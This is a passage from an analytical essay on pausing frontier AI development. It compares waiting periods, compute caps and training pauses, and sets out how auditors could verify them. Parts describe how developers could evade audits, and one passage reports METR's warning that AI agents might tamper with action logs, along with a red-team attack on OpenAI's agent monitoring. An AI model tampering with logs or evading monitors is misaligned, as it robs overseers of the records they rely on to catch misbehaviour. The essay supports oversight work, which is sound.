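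*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that would settle some of these questions. A developer would send an auditor a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a set number of days. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, partly because some problems, such as those that appear when many agents work together, take longer to surface. In an emergency, an auditor could approve early use of one named checkpoint, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

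The fingerprint gives the wait a definite starting date. Barring every use except safety testing avoids arguments about what counts as capability research, but it also delays harmless uses, such as answering employees' questions about holiday pay. The developer could keep training the checkpoint during the wait. annawang rejects a ban on that because developers would have an incentive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because improvements in training methods would accumulate during the wait and arrive all at once afterwards.

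Amodei has proposed a longer wait for the whole industry, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could increase substantially. It would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". Minor upgrades would presumably be exempt, so a regulator would have to decide how to treat ten small upgrades in a row. The AI Futures Project has suggested an even stricter rule, under which only AIs trained at least nine months earlier could take part in AI research.

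Häggström criticises Anthropic for adopting the 14-day period on its own but the longer one only if its competitors do the same. He argues that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do. Amodei says that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time. Modellers estimate that the 14-day version would delay much more capable AI by weeks and the longer one by months. Lifland also thinks the trial has some value as practice for the technique.

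The cost to Anthropic helps explain the shorter wait. The method that put the cost of a six-week wait for Heron at about $0.3 billion gives Northgate a cost of about $0.1 billion for 14 days and $0.4 billion to $0.5 billion for 60 to 90 days. If Heron doubled researchers' productivity, those costs would rise to about $0.5 billion for 14 days and $2 billion to $2.8 billion for 60 to 90 days. Waiting would be both more expensive for the developer and more useful if the model were better at research.

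None of these waiting periods would have closed the gap that opened with Mythos. If the wait had started on 24 February, when staff got the first version, Anthropic's researchers could have used the model for capability research from 10 March under a 14-day rule, or from 25 May under a 90-day rule, still two weeks before Fable 5 went on sale.

For models that can do most or all of AI research, Lifland would prefer that the developer release each one to the public before using it to develop the next. A rule could require this by tying the date when that use may begin to the release date. The developer would then have a strong reason to release quickly, which might improve public understanding but would put pressure on the people testing the model for misuse.

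## How much each kind of pause delays more capable models

The delay from a pause depends on what stops and how much of the developer's progress depended on it. If Anthropic's researchers had waited 90 days to use Mythos Preview, the company's next model would have been delayed by less than 90 days, because they would have kept working with the previous model, somewhat more slowly. Postponing a training run by six weeks also sets a developer back by less than six weeks, because its researchers keep improving their methods and its suppliers keep delivering chips.

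### Six weeks off, a few days late

Forecasters often measure progress in effective compute, which is the compute used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Doubling either one doubles effective compute.

Suppose Northgate had delayed the start of Heron's 20-week run by six weeks. Its researchers triple the efficiency of their methods every year, a gain of nearly 14% in six weeks. Suppose its stock of chips also grows 2.8-fold a year, the rate that *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) and the AI Futures Project use, which adds nearly 13% in six weeks. Together these gains give the delayed run 28% more effective compute per week, so it would match the original Heron after 15.6 weeks instead of 20. Northgate would reach Heron's level about 12 days late, and if it ran the full 20 weeks, it would have a better model than it first planned.

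Later models are delayed even less, because Northgate permanently loses only the help Heron would have given its researchers for six weeks. Heron makes research labour 20% more productive, which speeds up software progress by about 11% under Tadepalli's formula. Northgate therefore loses roughly four days of software progress over the six weeks. Software is about half of total progress in this example, so the delay is about two days. If Northgate uses the waiting chips for experiments, it makes up nearly all of that delay.

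The AI Futures Project used a much more detailed model and got a similar answer for Anthropic's delay from November to January. Lifland reports a median estimate that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

StanislavKrym quotes Amodei calling the same six weeks "very substantial", but Amodei was talking about the race between companies, while Lifland was talking about when dangerous AI arrives. In the Heron example, Northgate would pay well over $1 billion for a delay of a few days.

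A release pause may even make later models arrive sooner. Serving Heron to customers would have taken $160 million worth of chips a week, while Northgate's researchers use $250 million worth a week. If the researchers got all of the customers' chips, software progress would speed up by about 25% under Tadepalli's formula, which would add ten days' worth of progress over six weeks. The real gain would be smaller, because serving customers the older model would still take some of those chips.

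The effect of a scaling pause, by contrast, grows for as long as the pause lasts. If Northgate caps the compute in each run, it loses the half of its progress that comes from larger runs but keeps the half from better methods. Each month of the cap then delays later models by about two weeks. The delay would be longer if researchers couldn't tell which methods work without trying them in larger runs.

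### The AI Futures Project's estimates for waiting periods

Lifland's estimates for waiting periods use two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI that fully automates AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate nearly all white-collar work.

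Lifland estimates that SAR would arrive about two weeks later and TED-AI about four weeks later if Anthropic kept its 14-day waiting period throughout the rapid AI-driven progress. The 60-to-90-day period that Amodei proposed for the whole industry would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of wide distributions.

The longer estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. Amodei's version would probably exempt minor upgrades, so it would cause a shorter delay.

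The AI Futures Model, which produced these figures, simulates how compute and research labour improve training methods, and how better AI then adds to the research labour. One of its main inputs is the effective compute needed to automate coding, which nobody can measure in advance. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they first set this input from METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They now prefer to set the input by extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers.

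The model has already missed an important acceleration in AI progress. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the speedup the team later inferred from METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched the report, which gave a median date for SAR of February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team now thinks SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They have not settled why the model missed the acceleration.

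Changing one assumption can move the forecast dates far more than a waiting period does. ronbodkin built a variant in which AI improves slowly at judging whether a good test score reflects real value, which is one part of research. This variant puts TED-AI in February 2029. The date is June 2027 if AI instead improves at that judgement as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes it improves at research judgement generally. The 20-month difference is about four times the longest delay Lifland expects from a 90-day wait.

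### How a waiting period adds up

As a simplified example of where a waiting period's delay comes from, suppose Northgate has three steps left before AI can do all of its research, and each would take unaided researchers eight months. Its current AI assistants double research speed, so the first step takes four months. Each finished step produces an assistant that doubles the speed again, so the second step takes two months and the third takes one.

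With a half-month wait, Northgate's researchers begin the second step with the old assistant and do one month's work in that time. The other seven months' work takes 1.75 months at the new speed, so the step takes 2.25 months instead of 2. The third step also takes a quarter of a month longer, so the total delay is half a month, the same as the wait.

The table extends this to longer waits and to a cap on research compute, all in months.

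| | No limit | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait | Nine-month wait | Research compute capped at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 11.2 |
| Second step | 2 | 2.25 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Third step | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Total | 7 | 7.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 12 | 19.6 |
| Delay | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 12.6 |

A short wait costs half its length each time research speed doubles. If the same doubling comes in many small upgrades, each with its own wait, the cost rises to about 70% of the wait. For short waits there is a simple formula:

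delay ≈ length of the wait × ln(final research speed ÷ starting research speed)

Lifland did not calculate his figures this way, but the method helps to interpret them. His delay to SAR is roughly one wait, which corresponds to research becoming about 2.7 times as fast along the way. His delay to TED-AI is a little under two waits, or about two for the 14-day rule, which corresponds to research becoming five to seven times as fast. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, which is also about two waits.

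Under this formula, waiting causes no delay if better assistants don't speed up research, because the logarithm is then zero. The AI Futures Project sees this as a political advantage for its proposed nine-month rule. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to cause little delay, and it has its largest effect if they are wrong.

The example probably understates the effect of a nine-month delay. In it, researchers keep the assistants they have on the first day, but the AI Futures Project's rule would also take away any model that had finished training in the previous nine months. Northgate's researchers would then start the first step with weaker assistants than they have now.

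### Waiting or cutting research compute

A developer could also cap the share of its compute that it spends on capability research, instead of stopping a particular training run or use. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI drives its own rapid improvement, by about a year. They think this delay is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to agree on something more durable.

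Their example developer spends 64% of its compute on capability research, so the cap would cut that compute by a factor of 4.3. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes the intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, a 4.3-fold cut slows research by a factor of about 2.8, and the table applies this figure to every step. The resulting delay of 12.6 months is close to Dean and Larsen's year, but this is partly luck. If each step had taken twice as long without the cap, the cap would have added about 25 months.

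The AI Futures Project's August proposal was stricter. It would require companies to spend 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. The remaining 5% could go to capability research, and the project assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as that 5% would. By the same arithmetic as before, research would run at a little over a quarter of its normal speed.

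The cap causes more delay than the nine-month wait at first, but less later. In the table, the cap adds more than seven months to the first step, and the wait adds nothing. By the third step the wait is the stricter limit, at 4 months against 2.8 for the cap. In the AI Futures Project's own modelling, the nine-month rule likewise allows faster progress than the project's compute limits at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones.

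A month of delay is more valuable late in the process, because a developer near full automation faces greater danger from moving too fast and has more capable AI to help with safety research. The AI Futures Project concedes that limiting compute to a fixed share gains most of its extra time too early. But a cap takes effect immediately, which is useful because nobody knows exactly when the dangerous period will begin.

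elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, weigh the two directly. (The first name is Lifland's username on the forum LessWrong, and "deployment lag" is his term for a waiting period.) They find caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and say they may well change their minds. Politics aside, they would combine the two, to get the cap's immediate slowdown and the lag's longer-lasting one. If one were much easier to get adopted, they would push for that one.

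A freeze bars models above a fixed capability level from AI research for as long as it lasts. The AI assistants permitted under a lag keep improving, nine months behind the frontier, but those permitted under a freeze do not, so a freeze delays progress more the longer it stays in place.

### What if compute is the bottleneck?

All of the waiting-period estimates assume that AI assistants make research faster. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from a model in which they don't. In their main equation, the only input to better training methods is the compute that researchers spend on experiments:

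rate of improvement in methods ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the current efficiency of the methods and E is experimental compute. The exponent β sets how much harder further ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ sets how much extra compute helps. If compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and his co-authors combine this with the steady growth of METR's time horizons since 2019. They conclude that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute, so if one halves, so does the other.

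If compute growth slows from about 2028, as in OpenAI's own spending forecasts, a model that completes month-long tasks half the time is projected to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time is projected to arrive seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

In this model a waiting period causes no delay, because the equation doesn't include AI assistants. A compute cap still has a large effect. The model implies that a 4.3-fold cut sets a developer back by the time its compute would take to grow 4.3-fold, which is about 17 months at 2.8-fold growth a year. The figure is rough, because Whitfill and his co-authors didn't study such a cap and their equation ignores the months it would take for methods to adjust, but it is not far from Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year. A developer or regulator unsure which view is right can therefore rely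 more on a compute cap than on a waiting period.

The two views differ on whether more research labour, human or artificial, can speed up progress when compute doesn't grow any faster. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself without more chips. They accept that their forecasts would stop applying if one began.

The experiment doesn't test this assumption. It used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the training methods stay the same while the compute varies. Time horizons rose with compute along a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, levelling off somewhat at the top. This supports the link between compute and capability for a given set of methods, but doesn't show who or what improves the methods.

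More recent evidence suggests that labour matters, though how much is disputed. METR attributed roughly 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have increased its research compute to keep its faster researchers supplied with experiments, and that accounting for this puts AI's share below half. He concludes that the evidence favours rules restricting research compute. If he is right, Lifland's waiting-period figures are probably too high, although the waits would still delay progress.

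### Can a developer catch up afterwards?

A common objection to pausing is that progress catches up afterward, because the developer keeps receiving chips and collecting ideas during the pause and uses them all at once when it ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this would happen after a policy that restricts training compute only if someone suddenly reversed or evaded the restriction and progress could return to roughly where it would have been without the policy.

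Forethought quantifies this argument for a much larger pause, the AI Futures Project's plan for a US-Chinese deal that would hold back software progress from about 2030 while the world kept building chips. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal broke down in 2033, an intelligence explosion would run about 25 times as fast as before the deal, so one that would have taken a year might take two weeks. If the deal broke down in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times as fast and might take less than a day. Any country that broke the deal could also use every method the deal had banned.

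Forethought adds that a pause could create a danger that would not otherwise exist. If only a shortage of compute prevents a software-driven intelligence explosion, stockpiling chips for years during a pause could remove that barrier. A long pause may therefore weaken the argument that AI can't rapidly improve itself because compute is too scarce.

The stockpile from a company's own pause is far smaller. Suppose Northgate reaches a given level of capability two weeks late. At 2.8-fold growth a year, it has about 4% more chips than it would have had on time, which makes its next stretch of research about 3% faster under the AI Futures Project's estimate. If it arrives a year late, it has 2.8 times the chips and its research goes about twice as fast. A final stretch that would have lasted three months would then last six weeks, so Northgate would finish ten and a half months late instead of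 twelve.

Catching up therefore recovers little of the delay in this case, because the developer can't save more time than the remaining work would have taken. The larger worry is that the last stretch, when people most need time to notice and fix problems, becomes half as long. A developer that expected to watch each new model for weeks would have to do the same work in days, unless it kept some limit in place after the pause.

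Ideas saved up during a pause also help less afterward than saved-up chips do. In ronbodkin's model, researchers try ideas in small experiments and then run the best one at scale, where only part of the gain carries over. A developer that hasn't trained a large model for months will have many promising methods but know little about which ones work at full size. Testing them after the pause would take time and compute.

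The timing of a pause may matter more than its length. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) argues that a pause that ends before the critical period may add no time to that period, and may even shorten it. An early pause also stops the developer from learning when that period will begin. The essay recommends limits that people can tighten or relax as they learn more, such as a cap that rises at an adjustable rate. Raising a cap gradually also avoids a sudden catch-up. If Northgate raised its limit on research compute from 15% back to 64% over a year, it would phase in its extra chips instead of bringing them all into use on one day.

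## What outsiders can check about each kind of pause

A cap that rises from 15% of a company's compute to 64% over a year does little good unless someone outside the company can tell each month whether it is being followed. Outsiders see very little of what a frontier developer does, and some pauses are much easier to check than others. Anyone could see a developer openly break a release pause. Inspectors need records from inside the data centres to detect a broken training pause, and for a broken waiting period they also have to judge what engineers were trying to do with the model.

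### Withheld, or just unfinished?

If Northgate promises to withhold Heron and then starts selling it, customers, journalists and rivals will know the same day without having to inspect anything. None of the other pauses has this advantage.

The claim that Heron is ready and that Northgate is holding it back is much harder to check, because people who can't use a model can't tell whether it is withheld or unfinished. Northgate might say it was being cautious when Heron still needed two months of RL or was too unreliable to sell. It might also have a stronger model that it never mentions. The public learned of Anthropic's Model 2 from the company's own risk report.

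An honest developer could publish the date training ended, a fingerprint of the weights and full test results, and could let independent assessors run the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes before answering. The study ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, so METR may have known of that model weeks before the public did. An assessor with this access can confirm that a finished model exists and is better than any model on sale.

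Some breaches of a release pause would also be hard to notice. Customers send text to a server and get text back, without seeing which weights produced it. Northgate could answer some requests with Heron under an older model's name. Customers might notice better answers but couldn't prove why. Northgate could also sell a smaller model trained on Heron's output, and nothing in the product would show what it was trained on. It probably has little reason to serve Heron secretly, because companies release models largely to attract customers and can't advertise one they are hiding.

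### Counting the chips

If a developer breaks a training pause, there may be no public sign of it until a better model appears months later. Proposals for checking training therefore start with the hardware, which is expensive, bulky and made by few suppliers.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early design for checking AI training runs. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep enough records of each run to show inspectors how it had arrived at those weights. Inspectors would also monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

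Shavit had very large training runs in mind, but snapshots could also help check a promise like Northgate's to freeze Heron. Inspectors could compare snapshots of Heron taken a week apart, and any difference would mean that someone had updated the weights, whether through RL or another kind of training.

More recent proposals for US companies rely on the developer's own records and on auditors inside the company. One of the most detailed is Dean and Larsen's proposal for verified compute allocation disclosures, in which the company logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log includes the owner, chip type, hours used, code and datasets, with links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. Without those links, auditors would struggle to trace a training run back to an engineer who had an agent launch it. For inference, the log includes the model, the amount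 of text and whether the output is later used in training.

The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on NVIDIA's H100. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle. A third-party auditor verifies this work. Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the share of compute in each category, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.

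*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the check into two parts. Auditors must confirm that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't using any compute they can't see. The second part requires evidence from outside the logs. Suppose Northgate has 750,000 chips. Auditors could estimate that total from chip makers' invoices, rental contracts and the capacity of each data centre, then compare it with the logs. If the logs cover 705,000 chips, Northgate has to account for the other 45,000.

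Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their method too weak to verify a real slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that with stronger auditing the error could stay at about 6% despite those incentives, but this figure does not come from a trial.

If they mean 6% of all compute, Northgate could secretly use those 45,000 chips without exceeding the auditors' margin of error. Finishing Heron from week 12 takes about 134 million chip-hours, and 45,000 chips provide about 45 million in six weeks, so Northgate could complete a third of the remaining training during a six-week halt. The same margin would let a company with a 15% cap on capability research use 21%. By the arithmetic behind the earlier table of delays, that would shorten the delay from about a year to about eight months. Most of the benefit would remain, but only if the auditors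 achieve an error as low as 6%.

### Reading the chips' behaviour

Inspectors can learn something from how a company's chips are used, even if it won't let them read its code. A large pretraining run occupies a fixed block of chips for weeks. The chips work in step and constantly exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together and the network between them is busy. Work for customers consists of many small, independent requests, usually more in the daytime than at night.

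Pretraining should be fairly easy to tell apart from serving customers, but reinforcement learning looks like inference most of the time, with short bursts of training. A company that knew how inspectors classified jobs could also disguise a training run by adding pointless computation or breaking the run into pieces. How accurately inspectors could classify jobs in those conditions is an open question, and high accuracy on undisguised workloads would not settle it.

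Power records are better at showing whether chips are running than what they are running. They would reveal little about a training pause in which the developer moved its chips to serving customers, because the chips would use plenty of electricity either way. But Dean and Larsen's example company reports 7% of its compute as idle, which for Northgate would be 52,500 chips. If Northgate claimed that those chips were spares or awaiting repair while using them to train Heron, its electricity use would be too high to fit that claim.

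Northgate could also make its pause easier to check by leaving Heron's 100,000 chips switched off. In the earlier example, idle chips added about $0.3 billion to the cost of a six-week halt. A grid operator or landlord could confirm that the data centre was idle without learning anything about Northgate's methods. Auditors would still need to check that Northgate hadn't moved the run to rented chips elsewhere.

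A scaling pause is easier for inspectors to check than a training pause because they can ignore thousands of small jobs and look for runs near the limit. An honest developer would show them the compute used for each run and the results of capability tests. The main difficulty is that Northgate could train a model up to the limit, declare it finished, and then start another run from the same weights. Inspectors would have to add up the compute from every run that contributed to a model, including runs on earlier versions. A capability limit wouldn't require them to do this, but it is only as reliable as the tests used to measure capability.

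### Logs, interviews and whistleblowers

Once auditors have the logs, they need to know whether the labels are honest. Dean and Larsen would have each disclosure describe around 30 projects from those classed as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a share f of that compute is mislabelled, the chance that the sample includes at least one mislabelled project is:

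1 − (1 − f)³⁰

In the example of a slowed-down company, research that doesn't improve capabilities takes 11% of all compute. If Northgate hid capability work equal to 1% of its total compute in that category, the disguised share of the category, f, would be about 9%, and the sample would include some of it 94% of the time. If auditors recognised only half of the disguised projects they saw, the chance of catching at least one would fall to 75%, but it would return to 94% over two disclosures. The sample is therefore quite likely to catch disguised work, as long as auditors can investigate the projects and don't have to rely on the company's descriptions. It cannot find compute that never appears in the logs.

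Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about external compute and misclassified work, partly because companies could gain from both without anyone intending to deceive. If Northgate bought training data from an outside firm, the compute used to produce it would not appear in Northgate's records. Dean and Larsen want the company to state explicitly that it does not do this, in a document that carries penalties for false statements. They expect a chief executive who has to publish such a statement to work harder to make sure it is true.

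Outsiders can also gather evidence from the people who work on AI projects, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes whistleblower programmes and interviews for this. These can check many kinds of promise, including vague ones, whereas technical methods often verify only narrow claims about a model. For example, an interviewer can ask an engineer whether anyone has worked on Heron since the freeze began, something a power meter can't show.

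A company may retaliate against whistleblowers or intercept their messages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that employees visit a building that inspectors have physically secured. If every employee goes and all the visits last equally long, the company can't tell who reported something. This would be especially impractical for suppliers such as Amazon's cloud business, which has around 100,000 employees, but it looks feasible for an AI developer. If Northgate had 4,000 employees and each visit took 20 minutes, ten interviewers could see everyone in about three and a half weeks.

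The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, though it would still prefer auditors inside the company. Interviews can reveal a breach only if someone has noticed it. As AI agents launch and monitor more of the training runs, fewer employees may know what is running.

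Logs have a related weakness, because the agents may be able to tamper with them. METR warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record AI systems' actions as carefully as their most critical security systems. The same month, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported finding several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring of AI agents. An auditor who relies on such logs needs to know which people or AI systems could have changed them.

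### What was the model used for?

Auditors could check a complete ban on internal use much as they would check a training pause. If Northgate bans all internal use of Heron, any job in the logs that loads Heron's weights breaks the ban, whatever its purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also raises the speculative idea of running a small part of a model, such as one layer, only in a monitored data centre. Nobody could then use the model without the monitors knowing, provided the company would find it very hard to reproduce that part elsewhere.

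A waiting period is harder to check because most uses of the model are allowed. Suppose a Northgate engineer asks Heron to find out why a data-processing program is slow. The request is allowed if the program prepares customer invoices, but it breaks the promise if the program prepares text for the next pretraining run. The model, the engineer and even the code could be nearly the same in both cases, so the auditor has to find out what the work was for.

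Someone therefore has to read the sessions. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with some practice, and that AI could help them. A company might worry less about letting an AI auditor read confidential work, since the company can shut the auditor down and wipe its memory afterwards.

According to Lifland, auditors would also need to distinguish internal work from customers' work and account for all the company's compute, so that nobody runs the restricted model on hidden chips. They would have to check that no outside firm was using a publicly sold model to do AI research for the company, and that the company wasn't using a rival's model for its own research. Some customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no transcripts of their requests. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the log for those customers would record how much text the model processed but not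 its content, so if one of them were doing research on Northgate's behalf, the log would look like ordinary sales.

Exceptions for safety research make the auditor's job even harder. Suppose Northgate's safety team asks Heron to find RL tasks that reward cheating. Fixing those tasks makes the next model more honest, but also more capable, because it learns to solve the problems instead of cheating on them. The work is both safety research and capabilities research, and an engineer who wanted to use Heron early would naturally call it safety research.

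Dean and Larsen deal with this by counting any work that improves capabilities at all as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that this definition leaves many edge cases. It is hard to abuse, but it would classify much useful safety work as capability research.

The AI Futures Project instead suggests letting a company use a set share of its compute for safety research if it publishes the results and nearly all the code. A company that used that compute for capability research would cover the full expense but have to share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose. The project would start with about 5% of compute, little enough that it wouldn't matter if the company used it all for capability research, and raise the share to perhaps 25% if the scheme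 worked.

However, companies would be reluctant to run published experiments on their newest code and models, so they might learn less from safety research about the systems they actually use. The project would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold some details, but this would bring back some of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

### Measurable limits against safety cases

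A pause could depend on whether a model is safe rather than on the purpose of the work, which is hard to judge. Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about this approach. According to Lifland, Amodei's proposal would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. The AI Futures Project would instead cap the compute that companies use for capability research, largely because auditors can measure it.

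*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) gives the project's fullest argument against making progress depend on safety cases. In the version Westover criticises, a company must convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control, and must halt development if it can't. Westover's most important objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while under great pressure to let companies continue, so companies would probably carry on as before, but with official approval.

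Westover also objects that judging each deployment misses other dangers. Someone could steal a company's training methods even if the company never deployed a dangerous model. And a company that plans to stop only when danger is close may be unable to stop quickly enough.

The events of 2026 give these objections some support. The safety case for the training run that OpenAI stopped in September rested on a false assumption about internet access, but an auditor might well have accepted it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a pause had depended on that threshold, two careful groups with access to the same models might have disagreed about whether it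 should begin.

The AI Futures Project was less sceptical in August, when it described a well-run system of risk assessments as the ideal, because a compute cap slows careful and careless companies equally. A company that had to keep its measured risk low would have a reason to use safer but less efficient methods, or to withdraw one misbehaving model instead of slowing everything down. Its example was a limit of roughly 1% existential risk per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, their combined risk would be about 42%, close to the 40% the project thought achievable while the US stayed ahead of China.

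That example also shows how much depends on the measurement. If assessors judged the monthly risk to be 1% when it was really 3%, the total risk would be about 81%. Probably no one could reliably tell 1% from 3% for an event that has never happened. An auditor who underestimates a company's research compute by six percentage points has also made a serious mistake, but the result is a few months of delay.

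Amodei is confident in safeguards because he thinks the risks depend heavily on how companies build AI and that the right choices can make them very small. He does say Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The AI Futures Project expects that making AI safe will take many years. If Amodei is right, requiring safeguards rewards companies for building them, and a compute cap delays some models that would have been safe. If the project is right, a company will usually be mistaken when it claims that a very capable model is safe, so a rule that accepts such claims will fail for the models where safety matters most.

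The AI Futures Project has the better argument about what outsiders can check, though its advantage is smaller than the word "measurable" suggests. Auditors of a compute cap still have to judge which projects improve capabilities. But they are judging completed work that left records, and each mistake affects only part of the compute total. A hostile government would also find it harder to use a compute cap against one company, because it couldn't disguise favouritism as a judgement about risk. The cap's weakness is that a company can obey it perfectly while running a dangerous model.

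The two approaches also require many of the same checks. Under a safety-case rule, a company must stop training if its case fails, and Lifland points out that someone must then verify that none of its data centres is still training. Compute accounting would therefore be useful under either approach. Lifland also supports giving the government power to block unsafe training and releases, even though the judgements involved are contested, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks themselves.

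### What embedded evaluators have been given

Outsiders can get much of the evidence they need if the company lets some of them work inside it. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

Anthropic's first announced partner was the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. This is close to the access an assessor would need to check a training pause or a limit on internal use. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. But Anthropic also acknowledged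 in the announcement that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a six-person team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company does not want to publish information about compute and training because it is commercially sensitive, so it shows the information to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which focuses on biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

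The terms have become more favourable to evaluators. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier arrangement. They saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions under the new arrangement. Anthropic can still require METR to redact confidential information.

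In November, METR published its assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The team spent 11 weeks on it, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR reviewed data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether they affected its conclusions.

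Even with this access, METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Checking whether a company has kept a pause is often simpler. An evaluator could check the logs and report that Anthropic had started no large pretraining run before January, and this report would reveal almost nothing useful to a rival. With access to old chip bookings, the evaluator could also report when the run would otherwise have begun, and so whether the pause had delayed it by "at least six weeks".

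No embedded evaluator appears to have publicly confirmed any of the pauses of 2026. By 5 November METR had published several reviews based on work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but none was designed to check whether a company had kept a pause. METR may have had the opportunity to check one, because its 11 weeks fell between August and October and may have overlapped with Anthropic's pause on higher-risk RL tasks, and its team was already looking at data on training compute.

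Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR could not be a serious check on Anthropic. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

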